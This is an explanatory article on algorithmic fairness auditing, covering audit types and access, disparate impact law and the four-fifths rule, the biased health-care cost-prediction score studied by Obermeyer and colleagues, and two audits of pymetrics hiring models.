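# Finding unfairness in AI systems through algorithmic audits and oversight of how they are built

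## What a fairness audit examines and how it measures unfairness

An algorithmic fairness audit examines an automated system, or the way people built it, to find out whether the system treats groups of people unfairly. These systems score, rank or sort people, and so determine which job applicants a recruiter sees, which patients get extra care or which borrowers get a loan. The auditor measures the system against a stated expectation, which may be a law, an industry standard or the company's own published principles. An impact assessment is a more open-ended inquiry into what a system might do to people, and need not end in a pass or a fail. Fairness auditing borrows from financial auditing and from social scientists, who have long tested for discrimination by sending out job applications that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name.

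"Unfairly" covers a number of different faults, and an auditor who looks for one can easily miss the next:

- One group may get the favourable decision less often than another.
- The system may make more mistakes about one group, or more harmful ones.
- A proxy, meaning a variable that stands in for another, may bring back a characteristic that the developers left out on purpose, as a postcode can reveal race.
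- The developers may have chosen a poor prediction target, for instance arrests when they wanted to know about crimes.
- The training data may include too few people of some kind for the system to work well on them.
- A system that writes text or makes pictures may turn out stereotypes even when it decides nothing about anyone.
- A disabled person may fail on the format alone, as when software scores the speech of an applicant who stammers.
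- Many employers may buy the same system, so that one person meets the same rejection everywhere.

An auditor can look for these faults in the outcomes, the algorithm or the development process. To examine outcomes, the auditor takes records of real decisions and counts who received each result. To examine the algorithm, the auditor feeds it test cases or reads its code. To examine development, the auditor reviews what the developers chose to predict, whose data they collected, which tests they ran and who approved the release. Development governance means the rules, roles, records and approval steps that control those choices.

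Finding no unfairness in one of these places is only weak evidence that there is none in the others. For example, a résumé screener may give identical résumés the same score whether the name is a man's or a woman's, so tests that swap the names will find no difference. The employer may still advance far fewer women, because the screener rewards unbroken employment and more of the women took years out to raise children. Counting how many men and women advance would reveal that gap but not explain it. To explain it, the auditor needs to know why someone decided that unbroken employment should count, and whether anyone checked that it predicts good work.

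### Who audits, and who pays

In an internal audit, employees of the organisation that builds or uses a system examine it, and the organisation pays for the work through their salaries. In a contracted audit, the organisation hires an outside firm. A third-party auditor does not work for the audited organisation and may get no cooperation from it. The funding comes from a newsroom, a university, a charity or, when a regulator does the audit, taxpayers. People in the field often call these first-, second- and third-party audits, but they use the last term loosely. For example, the hiring-software vendor pymetrics drew an open letter of protest for marketing an audit it had funded as "third-party".

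Costanza-Chock and colleagues (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in algorithmic auditing. Of the 152 people who answered their survey, only 56 had taken part in an audit. Twelve described themselves as internal auditors, 16 as contracted and 11 as third-party. The field was small, and the survey may not represent it well. They found that internal auditors have the best access and the best chance of getting a fault repaired, but their employers seldom publish the results. In one exception, the public learned in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women.

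An auditor's employer also affects what the auditor examines. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that internal teams attend first to customers and regulators, because they can cost the company money. When a firm sells policing software to the police, for example, the residents of the neighbourhoods where officers use it have no say in what the firm tests. The paper also reports that Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models.

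### What the auditor can see

Auditors have different levels of access to the systems they examine. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with white-box and outside-the-box access. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's internal workings, including its numerical weights and the activity inside it as it processes an input. Grey-box access gives the auditor only some of these internals. Outside-the-box access covers source code, training data, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results. It also includes interviews with staff and the developer's help in running the code.

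One argument against relying on black-box tests alone is that a finite number of queries can prove that a failure exists but can't prove that none does. The result also depends on which inputs the auditor thought to try. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning, and a developer who knows the test in advance can correct the answers to the test cases without fixing the flaw. For example, a chatbot may pander to its users' politics. From outside, an auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. With access to the internals, the auditor can check whether the model's internal state differs between users who have said they are conservative and users who have said they are liberal. If no classifier can tell the two apart, that is better evidence that the chatbot doesn't pander than any number of harmless conversations. Training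 data and records also let an auditor trace a fault back to a decision, such as hiring an unrepresentative group of people to label the examples.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper, argues instead that black-box access is the minimum every audit needs. Code and documents describe a system in general, while queries provide evidence of how a particular system behaves, and auditors can repeat them easily however the system works internally. The two positions are compatible, since auditors need queries to see how a system treats real applicants but can't learn from queries alone why it treats them that way.

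An audit of outcomes needs decision records that include each person's race or sex, and neither kind of access supplies them. Under US employment guidelines, employers should keep such records, and enforcement agencies may draw an adverse inference in some cases when an employer has not. Elsewhere, the auditor may have to estimate each person's group or work without that information.

Companies object that deeper access could leak trade secrets. In response, Casper and colleagues propose safeguards that other industries already use, such as confidentiality contracts and secure rooms on the company's premises. They also propose software that lets an auditor test a model without copying it.

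### The internal audit, stage by stage

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, set out the standard form of internal auditing during a system's development in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. They argued that outside audits tend to happen after launch, when the system has already harmed people. They took their tools from industries with a long history of documentation. Aerospace provided the design checklist and "failure modes and effects analysis", in which engineers list the ways a design could fail before it does. The medical device industry provided the design history file, a running record of a product's development. Their framework has five stages.

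| Stage | What the auditors do | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the system is for and whom it might harm | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Work out who is building which part, interview them, start the list of possible failures | Map of the people involved; report on the interviews and fieldwork |
| Artifact collection | Gather the developers' records and note what is missing | Checklist; model card (a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups); datasheet (where a dataset came from and whom it covers) |
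| Testing | Try to make the system fail, starting with the worst risks | Results of the adversarial tests; chart ranking risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the stated principles and agree on repairs | Final risk analysis; mitigation plan; design history file; summary report |

Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with two invented projects. One is a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles. At the scoping stage it looks harmless, since the worst result is an annoyed customer. At the mapping stage, the team finds that the booth will fail people with autism whose faces show emotion differently, and people from cultures where one doesn't smile for a formal photograph. The datasheet shows that 77.8% of the faces in the training set belong to people aged 45 or under. Testing finds that the detector works worse for under-represented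 groups, and at the reflection stage the team can retrain it on more varied faces and leave the smile trigger off unless the customer turns it on. The other project is a tool to screen reports of child abuse. A false alarm may separate a family and a missed case may leave a child dead, so the audit may end with the company stalling or cancelling the project.

The framework has gaps that its inventors acknowledge. Developers' records are often scattered or missing, so the auditor may have to write them afterward. Internal auditors share an interest with the company they examine. The framework also has no general standard for how nearly equal a classifier's performance must be across groups.

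The internal audit of 2020 was essentially a company's review of itself, but in later practice an outside auditor uses the company's documents as evidence. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam and colleagues, 2024) describes an audit in which the company's own staff run the tests and write the risk analyses. An independent auditor then checks that evidence against published criteria and announces whether the system meets them. Lam and colleagues had carried out such audits under New York City's law on hiring tools. This approach is easier to scale because the auditor need not redo every test, but they concede that the risk of rubber-stamping is greater than when auditors test the system themselves.

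### Audit-washing

Rubber-stamping is one form of what the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* calls audit-washing, by analogy with greenwashing. A company audit-washes when it takes credit for an audit that was too weak to find anything or that nobody acted on. Google once submitted an outside privacy assessment that suggested perfect compliance, for a period in which several courts had ruled against it over its services. Facebook's civil rights audit, published in July 2020, is harder to classify because the auditors were independent-minded and their 89-page report was scathing. The company promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all, and it wasn't required to adopt any.

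A true result can also mislead. The facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups, using a method it credited to the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues observe in *Outsider Oversight* that this was irrelevant to the legal complaints about how the company had obtained the photographs. Public bodies can also miss unfairness. For years the US standards institute NIST tested commercial face recognition without comparing demographic groups, so it missed that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times as likely as white men to be misidentified.

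One proposed remedy is to accredit auditors, as states license accountants. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommend formal evaluation of auditors and "potentially" accreditation. Lam and colleagues make standard training and accreditation a condition of their kind of audit; courses had begun to appear by 2024, but without the backing of an official certifying body. Accreditation would address incompetence, but it would do less to stop a competent auditor from favouring a client to win repeat business. The same proposals therefore include rules on who chooses and pays the auditor and a duty to publish at least some results. Accreditation could also shut out the unlicensed journalists and academics who made many of the best-known discoveries of algorithmic bias. A law that opened company records only to accredited firms would limit them to black-box tests.

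### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Auditors need a measurable definition of unfairness, and the most widely used one comes from US employment law. The law restricts unequal treatment based on protected characteristics, such as race, sex or disability. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of such a characteristic, as a screener would if it deducted points for being a woman. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that appears neutral produces substantially worse outcomes for a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

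The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is the federal agency that enforces these rules. *Select Issues* (2023), its guidance on AI hiring tools, explains how a disparate impact case proceeds. Suppose an employer requires every applicant to pass a test of physical agility. The first question is whether the test screens out disproportionately many women. If it does, the employer has to show that the test is job-related and necessary to the business. Even then, the employer can lose if there was a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another test that would predict performance about as well and exclude fewer women. An employer can therefore have a large gap in pass rates and still be within the law.

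The last step matters especially for software because developers commonly produce many versions of a model, some about equally accurate. The EEOC warned that an employer might be liable for rejecting a less discriminatory version it had considered. The employer might also be liable if an outside vendor built the tool and wrongly vouched for it.

Federal agencies are retreating from the disparate impact doctrine. The Federal Trade Commission abandoned it on the argument that alleging discrimination without intent exceeds the agency's powers and in effect makes companies take decisions by race, as Law360 reported in *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The Education Department gave up the standard for schools in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old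 guidelines on selection, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, and the National Law Review reported that final action is planned for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. But the Civil Rights Act has its own disparate impact provisions, and Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that they remain one of the few tools for holding automated hiring to account, because they test any screening device by whether it measures what the job requires.

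### Selection rates, the four-fifths rule and the z-test

The arithmetic is simple. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who receive the favourable outcome, and the impact ratio compares that rate with the rate of the most successful group:

$$\text{selection rate} = \frac{\text{number selected from the group}}{\text{number of applicants in the group}}$$

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{highest selection rate of any group}}$$

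Under the four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny. The rule comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The text in the EEOC's 2024 edition generally treats such a ratio as evidence of adverse impact, but a smaller gap may also count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers.

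A significance test deals with the small numbers. OFCCP, the Labor Department office that checks the hiring of federal contractors, described its standard method in guidance last updated in 2019: a two-sample z-test for pools of 30 or more people. Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two selection rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the numbers of applicants, and $p$ for the pooled rate, that is, everyone selected divided by everyone who applied. Then

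$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

The denominator is the gap that chance alone would typically produce if both groups had the same prospects, so z is the observed gap as a multiple of that typical gap. OFCCP treated a z of 2.0 or more, in either direction, as significant because chance alone would produce one that large only about 5% of the time. For pools under 30, it used Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability directly instead of approximating it.

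Suppose 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance to an interview. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.40 and the impact ratio is 0.8, which is not below four-fifths, so the rule raises no flag. The pooled rate is 90/200, or 0.45, and

$$z = \frac{0.50 - 0.40}{\sqrt{0.45 \times 0.55 \times \left(\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{100}\right)}} = \frac{0.10}{0.0704} \approx 1.42$$

That is below 2.0, so the result also passes the z-test. If one fewer woman advances, the ratio drops to 0.78 and fails the four-fifths rule, but z rises only to 1.57 and still passes. If the original rates hold at an employer with ten times as many applicants, so that 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women advance, the ratio is still 0.8 and passes, but z is 4.49, a result that chance would almost never produce. The ratio measures the size of the gap, while z measures how hard the gap is to explain by chance, which also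 depends on the number of applicants. A trivial gap can therefore be statistically significant in a large enough pool, while a serious one may not be if the pool is small.

The ratio can also miss a large gap in failure rates when nearly everyone passes. If 99 of 100 men and 80 of 100 women pass, the ratio is 0.81, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, although women fail 20 times as often as men and the difference is statistically significant (z is about 4.4). For reasons like this, the EEOC called the rule "merely a rule of thumb" in 2023 and suggested that employers ask vendors whether they had relied on it or on a test of significance. OFCCP generally would not pursue a ratio below 0.8 unless the gap was also statistically significant.

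The guidelines are limited in scope in two ways that matter for AI tools. They start from the whole hiring process, and if the final result shows no adverse impact, the agencies usually won't examine each step. A skewed screening tool can therefore go undetected if a later stage happens to offset its effect. The guidelines also don't cover age and disability, which come under other statutes.

### Why equal selection and equal errors conflict

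Selection rates don't measure whether the decisions were right. An auditor who knows or has judged which applicants were suitable can instead compare error rates, meaning how often the tool rejects suitable people and how often it passes unsuitable ones in each group. A tool generally can't have both equal selection rates and equal error rates across groups when the groups differ in their base rate, the share of people who are suitable.

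A tool can have equal error rates across groups and still fail the four-fifths rule. For example, groups A and B might each have 100 applicants, with 60 suitable people in group A and 30 in group B. If the tool passes 80% of suitable applicants and 20% of unsuitable ones in both groups, it selects 56 people from group A (48 suitable and 8 unsuitable) and 38 from group B (24 suitable and 14 unsuitable). The impact ratio is 38/56, or 0.68, which is below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

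If the employer responds by selecting 56 people from group B too, at least 26 of them must be unsuitable, because only 30 people in that group are suitable. Those 26 are 37% of the group's 70 unsuitable applicants, compared with 20% in group A, so the error rates differ even though the selection rates now match.

A line of algebra shows that the numbers aren't rigged. If a tool passes a share $t$ of suitable people and a share $f$ of unsuitable people in both groups, and the base rates are $b_A$ and $b_B$, the gap between the selection rates is

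$$(t - f)(b_A - b_B)$$

The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or $t = f$. A tool with $t = f$ passes suitable and unsuitable people at the same rate, so it is useless for selection.

So the auditor has to choose a measure, and that choice depends heavily on whether the base rates are accurate. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, compared error rates when it analysed a score for predicting which defendants would reoffend. As Costanza-Chock and colleagues recount, it found that the score falsely flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. That comparison required a record of who had gone on to reoffend. In hiring the record is worse, because an employer learns how people perform only if it hires them, so the base rate among those it turned away is an estimate. If past managers underrated women, the data will show fewer suitable women than there were, and a tool can have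 equal error rates on those data while repeating the managers' mistake.

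## A health-care risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

The best-known case of a badly chosen prediction target comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied commercial software that helped a hospital choose patients for extra care. It found that Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score, although the software did not use race as an input. The manufacturer was already testing a repair when the paper appeared in *Science*.

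Hospitals and insurers use such scores to fill high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. These programmes are expensive, so places are limited. By industry estimates, scores of this type were applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent the primary care doctor some background from the patient's records and a prompt to consider enrolment.

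The software took each patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs from the previous year's insurance claims. It used these to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year, and the hospital treated that prediction as a measure of need.

Predicting cost was normal practice. The programmes exist partly to save money, and sicker people cost more on average. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies had built similar tools.

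### Sicker patients at the same score

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. All had insurance, 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare. Patients had reported their own race to the hospital. For each patient and year, the researchers compared the score with the patient's health, which they measured mainly by counting active chronic conditions.

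At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Diagnosis counts can miss illnesses in patients who seldom see a doctor, so the researchers also looked at laboratory results and vital signs. At the same score, Black patients had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than white patients. Based on earlier clinical research, the gap in blood pressure implied a 7.6% difference in mortality, and the gap in blood sugar implied a 30% difference.

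To estimate how this affected admission to the programme, the researchers ran a simulation. They took a white patient just above the cut-off and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically put forward for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

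An auditor who had looked only at selection rates would have concluded that the software disadvantaged white patients. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the cut-off, so the software selected them at a higher rate than white patients. Those shares imply an impact ratio of about 0.63 for white patients, which fails the four-fifths rule. But Black patients were also sicker, averaging 1.9 active conditions across the whole sample against 1.2 for white patients, and the gap in selection rates was too small given that difference.

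### Why one calibration check passes and the other fails

A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score go on to have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. Write $R$ for the score, $Y$ for the outcome and $E$ for the average. Then the condition is

$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{white}]$$

The result depends on which outcome the auditor uses for $Y$. The software passes when $Y$ is cost, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost similar amounts, with Black patients if anything costing slightly more. At the median score, Black patients cost 5,147 dollars and white patients 4,995, and in the top 5% of scores they cost 35,541 and 34,059 dollars. The same score fails when $Y$ is the number of chronic conditions, since Black patients at the cut-off had 4.8 on average and white patients had 3.8.

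Both results hold because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year on average. Among people with the same specific illnesses, the gap was $1,144. The health system also spent less on specialists and inpatient surgery for Black patients, and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

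Lack of insurance can't explain the gap, since everyone in the sample was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues point to earlier research on other barriers, such as transport, work and child care, and on distrust between Black patients and their doctors. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, and those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. Obermeyer and colleagues did not test which of these explanations accounted for the gap at this hospital.

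An invented example shows how the gap biases the score. Suppose a white patient with four chronic conditions will cost $10,000 next year, and a Black patient with the same four will cost $8,200. A model that predicts both costs perfectly gives the white patient the higher score. If the cut-off is $9,000, only the white patient gets a place. If each further condition adds $1,800, a Black patient needs five conditions to match the white patient's score. Leaving race out of the inputs doesn't prevent this, because the inputs include last year's bills, which already reflect the lower spending on Black patients.

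The same thing happens at every score. Suppose a white patient with $h$ conditions costs $a + kh$ on average, and a Black patient with $h$ conditions costs $a + kh - d$, where $d$ is the spending gap. If the score equals the true expected cost, then at any given score Black patients have

$$h_{\text{Black}} - h_{\text{white}} = \frac{d}{k}$$

more conditions than white patients. Real costs don't rise in such a straight line, but the formula shows why better prediction is no cure. The model here is already perfect at predicting cost, and the gap in illness remains for as long as $d$ is above zero.

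### What the hospital's records made visible

To find the fault, someone had to compare the scores with a measure of illness, separately for Black and white patients. A paired test would have missed it because race isn't an input, so two patient files that differ only in race get identical scores. The manufacturer could also have checked its predictions against actual costs for each group and found them accurate for both. The target was no secret, since the whole industry predicted cost.

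The researchers could do that because they worked with the hospital, a customer of the manufacturer. Its data included the scores, the inputs, the prediction target, the patients' self-reported race and, most importantly, medical records that showed how ill each person turned out to be. The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished the analysis, took no money from it, and signed no confidentiality agreement that limited what they could publish. A grant from the National Institute for Health Care Management Foundation paid for the work. From the manufacturer's point of view, this was a third-party audit that it could not stop by withholding access.

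Privacy law prevented the researchers from publishing the patient records. They instead released their code and a synthetic dataset of artificial records with similar statistical properties, so that others could at least rerun the analysis.

### Retraining on another target

The researchers then trained three models of their own on the hospital's data, excluding race and changing only what each model predicted. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They held back a third of the data from training and tested each model on it. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest, including their share of all costs and conditions.

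| Target of the model | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The chronic-conditions model was worse than the total-cost model at finding the most expensive patients, but almost as good at finding those with avoidable costs. Avoidable costs matter because, according to evidence the paper cites, these programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises and don't reduce costs across the board. The model trained on avoidable costs was better than the total-cost model at finding patients whose crises the programme might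 prevent, and it also selected more Black patients.

None of these models comes near the simulation's 46.5%. That figure is better read as a measure of how large the gap was than as the share a fair algorithm would select, though people often quote it as the latter. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a real model has to predict. It also replaced white patients only with Black patients, never with sicker white patients who had also missed the cut-off.

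Doctors did little to correct the score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Enrolling patients at random within each band of scores, at the hospital's actual rates, would have made the share 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the paper's test. If doctors had instead picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band, the share would have been 26.9%.

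When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or the training process. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. This is strong evidence that the target caused most of the problem, but weaker evidence that patients benefited, because the paper describes releasing the improved model as a goal and doesn't report a release.

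Even a model that predicts illness perfectly may not pick the right people. The hospital wants to enrol the patients the programme would help most, and it assumes that these are the sickest. Testing that assumption would require evidence of how the programme affects different patients, which data on costs and diagnoses don't provide.

Later researchers have used the case to study how to cope with a faulty target. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines which inputs a model should have when its target is only a stand-in for what matters. More inputs are not always better then. For instance, the distance from a patient's home to the clinic may help to predict spending, because people who live far away go less often, but reveal little about how ill they are. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025)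 tested AEquity, a method for detecting a biased target before deployment. With a sample of only 1,024 patients, half Black and half white, AEquity compared the same three targets and could identify the least biased. Developers can therefore check for bias early with a small sample, provided they have thought of a better target and have data on it.

### What health-care rules require in 2026

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied that ban to "patient care decision support tools" in *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, available in the eCFR. The term covers anything, automated or not, that a hospital uses to support clinical decisions. It includes tools for screening, risk assessment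 and eligibility, according to the law firm Manatt in *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, so a care-management score would very likely count.

Since May 2025, hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure a protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. This duty depends on a tool's inputs, not on what it predicts. The 2019 software would have triggered it only because its inputs included age and sex. A hospital that then checked for every kind of discrimination might have found the racial gap, but one that checked only the effects of age and sex would have missed it. If the manufacturer had also removed age and sex, predicting cost could still have caused the same harm, and only the general ban would have applied.

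These provisions were still in force in mid-2026. A federal court struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions in October 2025, but a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rest stands. Enforcement is more doubtful, and the American College of Radiology pointed to changed policy priorities, a reorganisation of HHS and the removal of online compliance guidance. HHS also ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI, the civil rights law that section 1557 relies on for race, so the department seems unlikely to pursue a hospital over an unintended gap like this one.

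Hospitals are also about to lose a source of information about the tools they buy. Since January 2025, federally certified health-record software has had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool it offers, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include the tool's intended use, training data, known risks and how its developer validated it. Developers also had to carry out risk management. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule from the federal office for health information technology, drops both requirements around the turn of the year. The law firm Reed Smith reported that the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness when it proposed the change.

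Disclosure alone might not have exposed the fault reported in 2019, because a developer could truthfully have said that the score predicted cost accurately for both races. But disclosure would have given hospitals a reason to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict. Hospitals can still ask vendors this before signing a contract, or compare the scores with their own patients' medical records, as the researchers did.

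## A hiring vendor audited twice: the code in 2020 and the decisions in 2026

Obermeyer and colleagues studied a hospital's records without help from the software's manufacturer. The hiring vendor pymetrics, which screens job applicants for large employers, cooperated with outside researchers twice. In 2020 a team from Northeastern University read its source code and found that the company tested its models for bias the way it claimed to. In 2026 a second team published an analysis of about 4.2 million recommendations that pymetrics models had made for real jobs. The team found adverse impact on Black applicants in about one in ten of the jobs it could test.

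### How pymetrics screened applicants

pymetrics scored people on how they played online games, not on their résumés. The core set was twelve games adapted from psychology experiments, which were supposed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. Nobody could win or lose. The software recorded how each person played and turned the record into numbers, 64 of them in the version that Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, the 2021 paper on the first audit.

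For each job, the company built a model from three groups of players:

- The employer chose 50 to 100 of its own high performers in the job, and they played the games.
- pymetrics drew a comparison group from its database of past players, to approximate the people who might apply.
- It also drew a reference set, typically of more than 10,000 past players who had volunteered their sex and race, with equal numbers from each group.

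The model was a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary that best separates two sets of examples. It learned to separate the employer's high performers from the comparison group, with no data on anyone's race or sex. The company then ran the model on the reference set and calculated the impact ratio of the lowest-passing group. The software searched combinations of game features for the most predictive model whose ratio met the four-fifths rule.

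Suppose a model that uses every feature passes 50% of the white players in the reference set and 38% of the Black players. Its impact ratio is 0.76, so it fails. Without one of the reaction-time features, it might pass 49% and 42%, for a ratio of 0.86. pymetrics could release the second version if it still identified high performers well enough. If no version was both accurate and fair enough, pymetrics asked the employer to reconsider which employees to use as examples, or abandoned the model.

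Applicants who scored below the 50th percentile were typically "not recommended", and those at or above the 70th were "highly recommended". pymetrics tested each model at both cut-offs because a model can satisfy the four-fifths rule at one and break it at the other.

### The audit of the code

Wilson and colleagues call their work a cooperative audit, in which the auditors don't work for the company but the company knows about the audit and gives them access. pymetrics also paid for the audit, which is why people objected to the label "third-party". The company's contract with Northeastern University set the price at $104,465, payable in three instalments.

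To protect their independence, the auditors had the money go to the university as a grant, paid in full before they delivered their findings, and didn't tell pymetrics which tests they would run. The company could read any publication 30 days in advance, start repairs and ask the team to remove proprietary information, but it couldn't edit the findings. Wilson published the contract, the budget and the final report on *Algorithm Audits*, a page on his website. The audit team wrote that report alone, though it redacted a section on model training at the company's request. Four of the 2021 paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, but according to the paper they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

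These safeguards limited the company's influence over the audit's findings more than over what the audit covered, because the two sides had agreed on the scope beforehand. The contract defined fairness as two conditions. Every model ready for release had to have an impact ratio of at least 0.8 between groups defined by sex or race, and pymetrics had to withhold any model that fell short.

To answer their five questions, the auditors spent a day with pymetrics staff and received internal manuals, the source code, and eight of the files in which the company's data scientists build models. One file was a blank template and seven came from real projects, but only one of the seven included its data, so the most detailed tests rest on a single model. At the end, the auditors watched a data scientist build and release a model, to confirm that the company used the process they had studied.

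| Question | What the auditors did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule as documented? | Read the source code | Yes, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups |
| Do the models use race or sex as an input? | Checked the training data and features | No, and they don't use obvious proxies such as postcodes either |
| Could an employer get a biased model past the tests? | Supplied manipulated employee data, for example with too many white men | No; the search either failed or produced a model that met the rule |
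| Could a careless or malicious data scientist release a biased model? | Reviewed the release procedure | The software wouldn't prevent it, but a checklist of over 100 questions and a second reviewer made it unlikely |
| Do assumptions made in preparing the data distort the bias test? | Repeated the test with other ways of filling in missing data | Not enough to change the result |

The last question took the most work. When a player skipped part of a game, pymetrics replaced each missing number with the median for all players. Black players had more missing numbers than others, and the groups also played somewhat differently, so the median could misrepresent Black players. To check, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues took complete data from 8,120 players, deleted some of the numbers and compared seven methods of filling the gaps (*Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the final report).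 The median produced the least realistic values. But when they retested the model on data filled in by the better methods, it still met the four-fifths rule, even at a cut-off that only the top fifth of players passed.

They also trained new models on the better data. One had a higher impact ratio than the original at that strict cut-off, but it identified 68% of the employer's high performers, compared with 75% for the original.

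The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, but they listed the audit's limits at length. They had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or examine groups defined by both race and sex, such as Black women. They made no claims about models that pymetrics customised for particular employers, some of whom could replace the four-fifths rule with another measure. They did not investigate whether the games measure anything relevant to a job.

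The auditors also couldn't establish whether the reference set resembled real applicants. pymetrics reported that the players came from 191 countries and that it had built models in 16 of 23 major occupational groups, but a pool this varied may still differ from the people who apply for one job at one bank. The auditors were somewhat reassured that the company said it retested models on real applicants after release and replaced any that failed, but the audit didn't cover those retests either.

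### The audit of the decisions

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined how the models treated real applicants. pymetrics gave them records of 4,197,168 applications, which 3,372,132 people had submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Each record included the game features, the score, the recommendation and, if the applicant had reported it, their race. The researchers' agreement with pymetrics let the company remove confidential information from the paper but not veto the findings.

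Unlike the first team, they couldn't see how pymetrics built the models. They also didn't know whom the employers hired. They counted "not recommended", the result for 41.8% of applications at the average position, as a rejection. This is reasonable because the average position drew 2,404 applications, and a manager was unlikely to read the ones at the bottom.

Across all jobs combined, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, so the vendor as a whole passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers from pymetrics reported a similar result in 2023.

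Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group only if it failed both the four-fifths rule and the z-test.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact, before correction for multiple tests | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) |
| Positions with adverse impact, after correction | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) |
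| Applications sent to those positions | 39,986 (25.87%) | 115,317 (14.74%) |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
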